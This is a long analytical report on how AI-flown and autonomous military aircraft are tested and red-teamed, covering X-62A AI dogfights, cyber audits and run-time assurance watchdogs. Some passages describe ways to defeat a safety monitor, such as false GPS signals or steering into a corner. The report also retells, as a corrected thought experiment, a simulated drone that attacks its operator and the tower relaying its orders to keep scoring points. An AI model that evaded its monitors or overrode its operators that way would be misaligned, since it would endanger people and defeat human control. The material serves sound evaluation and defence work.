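In July 2019 the same group moved to a 12-foot jet drone that could fly at about 250 knots, compared with 30 knots for the earlier drone. They again planned to let the autonomy fly out of bounds and have the watchdog take over, according to Casem's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*. Turning radius grows with the square of speed, so at the same angle of bank the jet's would be about 70 times as large. A watchdog that worked well on the first drone could easily have acted too late on the jet.

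These Skyborg flights used deliberately unsafe software to test the safeguards, not to find weaknesses in Skyborg's own autonomy.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

In run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted program monitors the complex one during the flight and takes control when the aircraft nears a safety limit.

The first part, the monitor, reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading many times a second and compares them with limits that the operators loaded before takeoff. Its checks don't depend on why the mission software is flying in a particular direction.

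The second part is the switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over. Switching at the boundary would be too late, because an aircraft can't stop or turn on the spot. The rule therefore has to predict whether the backup could keep the aircraft inside the boundary if it took control now. The monitor must switch to the backup while this is still possible.

The last part is the trusted fallback, a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or even prove correct. The Osprey's fallback was to fly to a safe point. Operators can then return control to the mission software or end the flight.

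Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second straight towards a boundary. It takes 0.6 seconds in total for the monitor to notice the problem, for the new command to reach the controls and for the drone to start turning. In that time it covers 50 × 0.6 = 30 metres. It then turns with a radius of 200 metres. By the time it has turned through a right angle and is flying parallel to the boundary, it has moved 200 metres closer. The monitor must therefore act at least 230 metres away. In general, the distance is

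*d* = *vt* + *r*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the total delay and *r* the turn radius. Small changes in the conditions have quite different effects on the answer.

| Case | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| The example above | 230 m |
| Total delay of 1.0 seconds | 250 m |
| Wind of 10 m/s blowing towards the boundary | About 300 m |
| Approach at 30° to the boundary instead of head-on | About 40 m |
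| Speed of 250 knots at the same angle of bank | About 1,400 m |

A monitor that always acted at 230 metres from the boundary would let the drone cross it in a strong wind. It would also interrupt many harmless flights along the boundary, where 40 metres would have been enough. Engineers can add a margin for wind and position errors, but every extra metre reduces the space the aircraft has to operate in.

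A major advantage of this design is that nobody has to understand the mission software. Testers can also keep the same watchdog while the mission software changes every day. The F-16 already has a similar system for avoiding collisions, in which the pilot is the untrusted component. It steers the aircraft away from an impending crash if the pilot isn't doing so.

But a watchdog enforces only the limits written into it, and it relies on sensor readings that may be wrong. In the earlier example of two jets patrolling the wrong area of sea, the altered patrol box was still inside the permitted airspace, so a watchdog would not have stopped them. False satellite signals would make the watchdog miscalculate a jet's distance from the boundary. If a jet always falls back to breaking off and circling when it nears the edge of its airspace, an enemy aircraft can also try to exploit this by luring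 it there.

The misbehaving software at Eglin was also a fairly easy test for the watchdog. It headed out of bounds, and King describes no attempt to get around the watchdog, so this was closer to a failure-path test than to red teaming. A red team might have written software that flew the drone into a corner where two boundaries meet, so that turning away from one would take it across the other. Or the software might have put the drone into a steep dive just before the watchdog took over, to test whether the fallback could recover.

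### Letting immature software fail in a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards uses as a flying laboratory. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a Cessna to a 747, and engineers have adapted it so that trained software can fly it. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the school, said the X-62A could test "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without putting the crew or the jet at real risk.

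Two protections make it possible to test-fly software that may misbehave. A safety trip system disconnects the experimental software when it reaches a limit, and safety pilots in the cockpit can disconnect it at any time. Approval to fly therefore depends mainly on these protections rather than on each new agent. Researchers could fly an agent, change it based on the results and fly the new version within hours, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Ordinary flight-control software usually goes through a long review after each change.

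A safety pilot does the same job as a software monitor. The pilot can notice odd behaviour that no rule covers, but needs time to react. In the closest of the X-62A's dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who first had to recognise the danger might not have turned in time, so the automatic limits were important. They are even more important on a CCA, which has no pilot aboard.

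The school is still adding protections. In April 2026 its researchers tested stricter safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by the operator, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. They also put a third party's agent on the jet during the same tests.

### The dogfights

Trained agents made their first 12 flights on the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some came from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme and fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. Others came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme and practised dogfighting, also against simulated opponents. Engineers could switch between the two sets of agents in minutes.

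By September 2023 the ACE agents were ready to face a crewed F-16. The testers began with manoeuvres in which the AI defended itself, then let it attack, and finally flew the two jets nose to nose. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) gives the Pentagon's total of 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the same period. According to FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers updated the flight control laws and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight.

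Edwards Air Force Base announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. FLYING Magazine reported that the AI kept to all the training rules, which cover such things as minimum distances and safe lines of fire. In their announcements, officials did not say how often the automatic trips disconnected the software. An agent could have reached a limit repeatedly during a flight without the pilot having to use the switch.

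Officials haven't disclosed who won the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, declined to say because the outcome was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. It's also unclear how many times the AI faced a human pilot in the air that September, because the magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, while the Pentagon counts 21 in total.

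Hefron told Defense One (2024) that asking who won missed much of the point, since the tests were meant to show that such agents could be tested safely. This is a fair answer for a first series of flights, but it means the public evidence is about whether the agents were safe to fly with. There is very little public evidence of how well they would survive a determined enemy.

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said of DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say whether he meant simulations, flights or both. Hefron said that the AI had consistently beaten humans in simulation, but those simulations lacked the rule against overloading the airframe that engineers added before the flights. Some of the simulated wins may therefore have depended on turns that would have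 damaged a real jet.

On 2 May 2024, Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat during engagements with an F-16 whose pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience. He described the result as "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). Three versions of the AI flew about ten or a dozen situations between them, around four each, which is too few to rank the versions or to tell an even fight from a moderately uneven one.

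The Air Force has since expanded this work. AI agents now routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, which names combat beyond visual range as the next step. Standard F-16s at Eglin now carry a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use them for fights involving several aircraft, and Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how far combat AI can be trusted (DARPA, 2026).

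### Is a fighter pilot a red team?

The F-16 pilots were real opponents who wanted to win, which brought these flights much closer to red teaming than most tests of autonomous aircraft. But the pilots weren't quite a red team, which needs freedom to choose its own moves, enough attempts to learn from what it sees, and the aim of making the software fail.

A dogfight gives the pilot the first of these, within limits. Testers chose the starting positions, and in some engagements one aircraft began at a disadvantage. Training rules excluded the most dangerous manoeuvres, a sensible precaution given that F-16s and F/A-18s had, according to Valpiani, suffered dozens of mid-air collisions over several decades. If engineers changed the agent overnight, the pilot had little chance to learn its habits. A pilot trying to win will usually fly well by human standards, but in simulation the robot blocker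 beat its opponent by lying on the ground, a tactic that no one trying to play the game well would have chosen.

The computer-generated opponents of December 2022 might have come closer to red teaming. Edwards Air Force Base called them "constructive AI red-team agents", but "red" often just means the enemy side in an exercise. The Air Force account doesn't make clear whether developers trained them to beat the particular agents on the X-62A, which would make them adversarial policies, or whether they were simply other programs that could dogfight and served as practice opponents.

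It would be useful to freeze one version of the agent for several weeks and have a few pilots fly against it repeatedly. The pilots could compare notes each evening, look for anything the agent always did, and try to exploit it the next day. Testers would record each trick that worked and how many attempts it took to find. Freezing the software would slow development, which is probably why a programme that was still changing its software every night didn't do it.

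### Enemies that exist only as data

Testers can fly a real aircraft against a simulated opponent. Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real aircraft (live), people in simulators (virtual) and computer-generated forces (constructive). Supporting this kind of testing is the second function of the watchdog system at Edwards and Eglin. Because the watchdog sits between the autonomy and the rest of the aircraft, it controls what information the autonomy receives. It can add a simulated contact, let the autonomy steer the real aircraft in response, and then move the contact according to what the aircraft did. In the February 2019 flights, the hand-launched drone tracked a simulated ground vehicle in this way.

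In a larger demonstration at Anduril's Texas test site in 2024, four jet drones were flying a defensive patrol when an operator added a simulated Chinese J-35 fighter to their shared picture. The operator ordered one drone to intercept it, and the other three moved to fill the gap. The interceptor then got permission to fire and scored a simulated kill. The drones had no cameras or radars of their own, so they could react only to what they received over the data link.

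Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* reports that the demonstration "followed a tight script". Afterwards, visitors asked what would happen if the enemy disrupted communications between the drones, or if the J-35 shot down the first interceptor. Anduril answered that handling each of these situations would need more software development. A red team would have started with those questions, and Anduril's answer revealed more about the software's limits than the flight did. However, the answer is more than two years old and may no longer apply to the software on the FQ-44.

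In June 2024, Lockheed Martin's agent flew a real L-29 training jet against a virtual adversary at the University of Iowa. Each flight contained eight test cases, from head-on fights to defending against a missile (Lockheed Martin, 2024). Planned cases like these let engineers compare one version of an agent with the next, but they also set the opponent's actions in advance.

In late 2025, during a project called Have Remy, the X-62A received a false warning that a surface-to-air missile was approaching, and its AI dodged without help from the pilot (Defense One, 2026). Lockheed had developed dozens of agents for this and trained them on simplified, randomised missile attacks, according to Aerospace America. Varied training should help an agent handle situations it hasn't seen, but it is different from facing an enemy who has studied how the agent dodges and times a second missile to arrive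 at the end of the turn.

A simulated enemy is by far the safest kind to let manoeuvre freely, because it can't collide with anyone. Testers could have a trained adversarial policy control the simulated enemy and send its movements to a real drone as data, with the watchdog ready in case the drone responded dangerously. The enemy could then try manoeuvres that no safety board would allow between two real jets. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a flight. The main drawback is that the data bypasses the drone's sensors, so the flight can't show whether glare, decoys or a poor radar return would have confused the drone first.

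In April 2026, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor to find its target, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* identifies the target as a crewed T-38, a small training jet. The AI locked on to the target itself, which human operators had done in earlier tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Kohler's official account mentions no effort by the target to evade or to deceive the sensor, but a future opponent could try to deceive it by physical means, because the agent depends on it.

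### Large exercises and CCA flights

The name of a military exercise can suggest more opposition than an aircraft faced there. In June 2021 an MQ-20 Avenger, a large jet drone, flew with Skyborg's software for two and a half hours at Orange Flag, a large test event at Edwards Air Force Base that brings many kinds of aircraft together. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* describes the drone following navigation commands, respecting geofences and staying within its flight limits, but doesn't mention anyone playing the enemy. The same software release had flown on a different drone two months earlier, which is good evidence that it was portable.

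In spring 2026, the Experimental Operations Unit's own operators flew every sortie of a YFQ-44A exercise at Edwards, without engineers or test pilots at the controls. The exercise was meant to show that the unit could deploy the jet and keep it flying in a contested environment, where an enemy is attacking bases, links or aircraft. But TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* mainly describes logistics and procedures, and it doesn't describe an attacker.

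Judging by the public account, that was a missed opportunity. From a simulated forward base, the operators used one rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the taxi and takeoff, give the jet tasks in flight and collect its data afterwards. That laptop would be an obvious target for a red team, and it closely resembles the maintenance computer in the patrol example. A team could have tried to alter one mission plan while the unit was preparing the aircraft for its next flight, and testers could have timed how long anyone took to notice.

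Colonel Helfrich, the Air Force's head of fighter purchasing, defended the quick approach by saying that an "85 percent solution" in the hands of operators today was far better than a perfect one that never arrived. He is probably right about faults that operators will meet in ordinary use, such as a confusing display or a slow refuelling procedure, because early use will expose them. The argument is weaker for flaws that an enemy can trigger, because an enemy that finds them will choose to fight in the conditions that trigger them.

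In the Pacific exercise Valiant Shield 2026, the unit worked with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that the aircraft flew alongside an F-15EX fighter and took part in a trial of refuelling and rearming at a forward site. These activities tested cooperation and ground support.

Most of the autumn's CCA flights, such as the one an F-22 pilot directed, were also demonstrations of control and coordination. The formation flights Stassis reported in November included air-combat tactics. Tactics are the part of the software that an intelligent opponent could exploit, so testing them against an opponent free to choose its own moves would be especially valuable. The public reports focus on what the jets achieved together rather than on any attempt to disrupt their formation.

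Emerald Flag could be different, because its planned mission implies an opponent. Four CCA prototypes, two of each design, flew to Florida in early December for the exercise, which a test wing at Eglin has run since 2020. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it the prototypes' largest evaluation so far. They are to join crewed fighters in an offensive counter-air mission, an attack on an enemy's air force and the defences that protect it.

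In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said the CCA part would be small, and that it would build trust as well as answer technical questions such as "does the radio work properly?" Trevithick and Altman add that the exercise usually focuses on networks and command and control. Officials haven't said whether the opposing side may jam the CCAs' links, study their behavior or target them specifically. No results were public by 5 December.

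| Flights | Who or what played the enemy | Free to seek out weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
| Skyborg at Orange Flag, 2021 | Nobody described | No |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Computer-generated agents | Unknown |
| Osprey MK III, 2023 | The drone's own software | No, it had a planned fault |
| X-62A, September 2023 and May 2024 | Human F-16 pilots | Partly, within set starts and training rules |
| Anduril's drones in Texas, 2024 | A simulated J-35 | No, it followed a script |
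| L-29, June 2024 | A virtual adversary | Apparently not, in eight set cases per flight |
| X-62A, late 2025 | A simulated missile warning | No |
| X-62A, April 2026 | A crewed T-38 | No sign of it |
| YFQ-44A with the Experimental Operations Unit, spring 2026 | Nobody described | No |
| MQ-28 at Valiant Shield, 2026 | Nobody described for its trials | No sign of it |
| CCA tactics and formation flights, autumn 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
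| CCAs at Emerald Flag, December 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Only the human F-16 pilots clearly had much freedom, and even they fell short of a red team. Scripted flights still have to come first, because an aircraft that can't hold formation or obey a geofence isn't ready for a clever enemy, and its failure against one would be hard to interpret. But a programme under pressure to deliver may stop after the scripted flights, particularly when they have impressive names and have gone well.

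### What a flight adds to a simulation

Flight tests expose the software to conditions that a simulator's builders may have left out, such as changing wind, dropped radio messages, conflicting sensor readings and unexpected computer delays. The X-62A team found no major problems on its first flights but did see some differences from the simulated results, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

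In the watchdog example, the answer of 230 metres depends on a total delay of 0.6 seconds. If engineers had taken that delay from a simulator and the real delay was 1.0 seconds, the drone would fly 20 metres past the boundary every time, even with a carefully written switching rule. Measuring the delay in one flight could reveal the mistake.

Flights can also improve the simulator, so even a few can make every later automated search for failures more credible. In Have Remy, Test Pilot School students flew more than 100 test points, which are short, planned trials within a flight. When the AI did something unexpected, engineers recreated it in simulation and had an update ready within hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*.

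These flights are still far too few to establish a low failure rate. The exact version of the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate per flight of about 45% after five clean flights, as at Eglin, and about 13% after 21. Counting the 27 intercepts of April 2026 individually would lower the bound to about 10%, if all of them succeeded. But intercepts flown on the same day, with the same software, in the same weather and against the same type of target aren't really independent trials.

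The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of the software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, so in effect it tested a series of related programs about once each. This was a good way to improve the agents, but it produced little data on how any one version performed.

Those agents will not fly on a CCA either. According to DefenseScoop, Brigadier General Douglas Wickert, then commander of the test wing at Edwards, said the Air Force was using them to learn how to test and train future AI. The CCA's mission software will therefore need its own flight tests, without safety pilots and, at some point, against opponents trying to find what it does wrong.

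## Audits and failures in service

The Air Force publicises its test flights but keeps its red-team reports secret. GAO, Congress's audit office, can read such reports, and in October 2018 it published a summary of what testers found when they attacked American weapons under development. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cyber vulnerabilities that could stop the weapon from carrying out its mission.

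The auditors read test reports on a selection of weapons and interviewed officials from nine programme offices. They chose the nine to cover every service and to include heavily connected weapons, so the group was not a random sample. They did not name the offices or the weapons. They also did not report an average break-in time or an overall detection rate, so the findings are mostly individual incidents.

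### One hour to get in

In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw.

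A Pentagon test official objected to these timings because an enemy can spend months or years on a break-in, so it hardly matters whether a password took hours or days. The objection is sound, but the tests are still informative because most of the teams had little time and used basic to moderate techniques. Such a team is unlikely to find any particular flaw, so if these teams nearly always found a serious one, the weapons probably had many.

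Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or outsiders with physical access to the equipment. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) with the same defenses would resist an attack by radio but not one from a maintenance computer.

Weapon operators often didn't notice the test teams' intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". In a third test, software correctly flagged the intruders, but the operators had learned to ignore its warning because it was always red. When one team rebooted a system, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. Prototype aircraft also have many faults that aren't caused by attacks, so a ground crew could easily mistake an attack for one of them.

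### One repair out of twenty

Testers also found weapons that still had vulnerabilities identified in earlier assessments. In one case, the programme had corrected only one of 20, and the test team used some of the rest to take control. Programme officials told GAO that they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being implemented. In another test, the team exploited 10 previously identified vulnerabilities.

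The repair rate of one in 20 comes from a single programme, which GAO may have chosen because the rate was so bad. No overall repair rate for American weapons appears to be public. Some delays are also justified, because a bad patch could be catastrophic in an aircraft. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months.

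Many programme officials, including some whose weapons nobody had tested, believed their weapons were secure and pointed to the security controls they had installed. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra access makes up for the far greater time and money a real enemy has. The officials' complaint is reasonable as a point about how soon an enemy would get in, but it doesn't justify leaving the flaw unrepaired.

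GAO concluded that the Pentagon knew about only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its weapons. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Teams looked for the easiest way in, so they had little reason to catalogue the others. In at least one case they were not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it. The same restriction would matter for CCA, since an enemy might well start with the companies that write the aircraft's mission software.

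These results mostly reflect practices from before 2014, when the Pentagon began rewriting its rules. GAO warned that weapons designed under the new rules might not reach operational testing for many years.

### The latest results

The Pentagon's testing director (DOT&E) publishes ratings every year. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers whether systems can do their missions (effectiveness), whether units can keep them working (suitability) and whether they can withstand attack (survivability).

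| Rating | Systems that passed, fiscal 2016–2024 | Systems that passed, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The rise in survivability is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would be survivable about one time in eight. The Director also rates different systems each year. Of the six that fell short in 2025, four were not survivable and two were only partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

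DOT&E published 28 evaluations that year. In ten, it lacked the data for a full judgement because testing took place early or the system went to units early. It rated the testing as fully adequate in 16 of 26 cases. The limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test, a problem GAO had described seven years earlier.

Programmes on the Pentagon's fast route, the middle tier of acquisition, often leave cyber testing until late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of 19 had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cyber assessments before moving to another route, compared with three of 12 the previous year. Fewer of the large traditional programmes were finishing their assessments before key events, too. GAO measured all of them against guidance from 2020, so these figures don't show whether the Pentagon's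 new cyber manual is working.

The B-52 bomber's engine and radar upgrades are each scheduled to undergo two key cyber tests after production starts. Officials defend the radar schedule by pointing out that some fighters already use the design. GAO replies that late tests leave little time or money for repairs. A radar that is secure in a fighter could also become vulnerable when engineers connect it to a bomber's older computers.

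Neither DOT&E nor GAO gave CCA its own chapter, so the main public audits contain no results from red-team attacks on the aircraft. DOT&E's omission is unsurprising because the first prototype flew only about a month before the fiscal year ended.

### Too few attackers

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has complained for years that the Pentagon's red teams are weaker than the enemies they imitate. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 describes a widening gap between the capabilities of the red teams and those of foreign states. It draws on nearly 40 assessments with military commands and services and more than 60 operational cyber tests.

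DOT&E reported that shortages of staff and resources still limited tests against state-level red teams in fiscal 2022. A year later, it said that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had critically disrupted missions. It also asked for more red teams, because commanders wanted more realistic enemies in their exercises. Congress has since requested a review of the cyber red teams and a report on testing whether AI systems survive attack, and DOT&E lists both as complete.

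The 2025 cuts left the Director's office with 30 of its 126 authorised civilian posts, and its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that cites GAO. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that remaining staff told auditors they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which matters for any aircraft that depends on radio links. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

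### What the auditors cannot show

Readers of GAO's 2018 report can't tell whether any of the flaws it describes were repaired. The auditors left out details that could identify the weapons, and the Pentagon reviewed the text before publication. Congress was to receive a classified briefing. There are sound reasons for this secrecy, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an enemy, but it also protects a programme that has repaired nothing.

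Many of GAO's yearly figures come from a questionnaire that programme offices fill in themselves. The figures record whether an assessment took place on time, so a programme that ran a weak test early would look better than one that ran a rigorous test late.

The number of published failures also depends on how closely programmes are examined. Military Times reports that programmes left the Director's list for several reasons, including completed testing, cancellation, mergers and the office's decision that oversight was no longer needed. If the Director reports fewer failures next year, weapons may have improved, or a smaller office may have examined fewer of them. The public record is further skewed because programme offices announce successful flights, while successful red-team attacks usually stay classified.

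When an enemy defeats a drone in war, the wreck and often a video may appear in public, which makes the failure harder to keep secret. But both sides then have reasons to mislead people about the cause.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have lost very large numbers of drones to jamming. In May 2023, researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. The scale of the problem is well established, but the figure is an estimate that relied on Ukrainian sources, and it includes drones that crashed or were shot down. Most of the drones were small, cheap and remotely piloted.

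The US Army had chosen a quadcopter from the Californian company Skydio for short-range reconnaissance, but the model also did poorly when the company sent it to Ukraine. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, acknowledged in 2024 that it had not been a success at the front.

A red team with good jammers could probably have found that weakness before the war. It would have needed a suitable place to use them, because strong jamming can interfere with civil aircraft and phones far beyond a test range. The Director's office still wants more emitters, and more kinds of them, so that test ranges can reproduce the crowded radio conditions of a modern battlefield.

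How fast the Russians adapted would have been much harder to predict. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70% of Excalibur shells, American artillery rounds that steer by satellite, hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Within six weeks, he said, only 6% did, because the Russians had adjusted their jamming. Good results from a trial in the first week would no longer have been valid by the seventh.

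The shell and the quadcopters are simple compared with a CCA, which can carry better antennas and more than one means of navigation. The Russian adaptation is still relevant, because an enemy that fights the same aircraft every day gets a great deal of practice. To imitate this, a red team would need to test the aircraft for months and have permission to change its own equipment.

### The aircraft Iran captured

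On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. Days later, Iranian television showed the aircraft almost intact, with banners hiding its underside. President Obama publicly asked for it back.

Accounts differ on how Iran got the drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its communications and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He blamed the damage to its underside on a small difference in altitude between the two places. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

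The RQ-170's good condition makes a missile hit unlikely. Iran may have deceived its autopilot, but the drone could also have lost power and come down fairly gently. The White Sands experiment, six months after the loss, showed that false GPS signals could deceive a civilian receiver. The RQ-170 probably had encrypted satellite navigation as well as motion sensors, which would have made it much harder to deceive. Iran has published no data that would show what happened, and the United States has not released a full investigation.

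If Iran's account is true, a red team could have found the weakness by testing how the drone behaved when it lost its link while receiving false position data. If the drone broke down, ordinary reliability testing would have been more likely to catch the fault. In either case, a red team could have asked how much an enemy would learn from a drone that came down intact. Iran later built drones of a similar shape, and Israel shot one down in February 2018.

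An enemy who recovered a crashed collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) with its mission software readable could run the software repeatedly and train an opponent against its tactics. Researchers beat the Go program KataGo this way, because they could run it as often as they liked. Every other CCA running the same version would share any weakness the enemy found. The Air Force plans to have about 1,000 of these aircraft and should expect to lose some over enemy territory. A red team could therefore be given the software from the start, on the assumption that an enemy will eventually have it.

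### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade an attack. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

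The story spread around the world as an account of an Air Force experiment, and some versions implied that a person had died. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run.

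The story is therefore not evidence of a failed test or a failure in service. The worry behind it is reasonable, because trained software does exploit badly written rules, as one dogfighting agent did with its scripted opponent's minimum height. But the behavior of Hamilton's drone was imagined, so it can't show how likely a real drone would be to attack its operator. Anyone who read the scoring rules could also find the flaw without a red team, because the rules gave points for destroying targets and none for obeying orders.

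### Field early or test longer?

Many officials want to give aircraft to units early and improve them through frequent updates. They argue that real use reveals more than long testing. Critics answer that aircraft will then go into combat with flaws the Pentagon already knows about.

One argument for speed is that major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO. If testers attacked an aircraft at the start of that period, the enemy they imitated would be 12 years out of date by the end. Judging by the Excalibur figures, even six weeks can be too long.

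Early flying can also expose faults quickly. A flight revealed the autopilot error that destroyed a YFQ-42A, and General Atomics was flying the type again with new software 45 days later. The error might have remained in the design if the Air Force had spent that spring on further paper reviews instead. The case is good evidence for early flight testing but weaker evidence for early fielding, because the aircraft was a prototype and no unit was relying on it.

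The Predator drone is a better example of early fielding. The United States sent it to the Balkans in 1995, a year after its first flight. In 2001 the Pentagon's testing director judged it neither effective nor suitable, but it became one of the most valuable aircraft of the war in Afghanistan.

The Predator is also one of the critics' best examples. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had found recordings of the drone's unencrypted video on Iraqi militants' laptops. The militants had intercepted it with cheap commercial software. They could see what the drones were watching, but don't seem to have taken control of any aircraft. According to the newspaper, American officials had known since the 1990s that the video was unencrypted, but assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to exploit it. A red team would almost certainly have found this weakness, which remained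 unfixed after years of operational use.

Critics can also point to the ten evaluations for which DOT&E lacked enough data. Software can change too quickly for testers to keep up. DOT&E had too little data for even a preliminary judgement of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems for US Cyber Command, and said that adequate testing would require a regular schedule. Some DOT&E staff also told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid certain tests.

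Much of this disagreement is about how effectively updates repair flaws. Suppose an aircraft enters service with 20 known flaws and receives four updates in its first year. If each update repairs half of the remaining flaws, about one is left at the end of the year, and frequent updates are a strong argument for early fielding. If each repairs only one in 20, about 16 are left and the enemy has had a year to find them, so frequent updates are almost no argument for early fielding.

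Longer testing also finds flaws without ensuring that anyone repairs them. The programme that repaired one of 20 flaws was still developing its weapon, so its managers had the time that critics of early fielding ask for. They already had a list of flaws to fix, and another year of testing would mostly have added to it.

Some reviewers say programmes do not have to choose between speed and testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended continuous testing, including during training and operations. GAO wants programmes to start with mature technology, deliver a basic version sooner and improve it in cycles. In a separate review of test policy, GAO recommended involving testers in planning from the start and repeating tests as the design changes. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of that review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected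 one.

This approach would suit CCA, but it requires red teams to return after each major update, and the Director's reports suggest there are already too few teams. The Air Force could make better use of the teams it has by setting a deadline for repairing each serious flaw and naming an official outside the programme office who must agree to any delay. It could also publish the share of repairs completed on time without describing the flaws.
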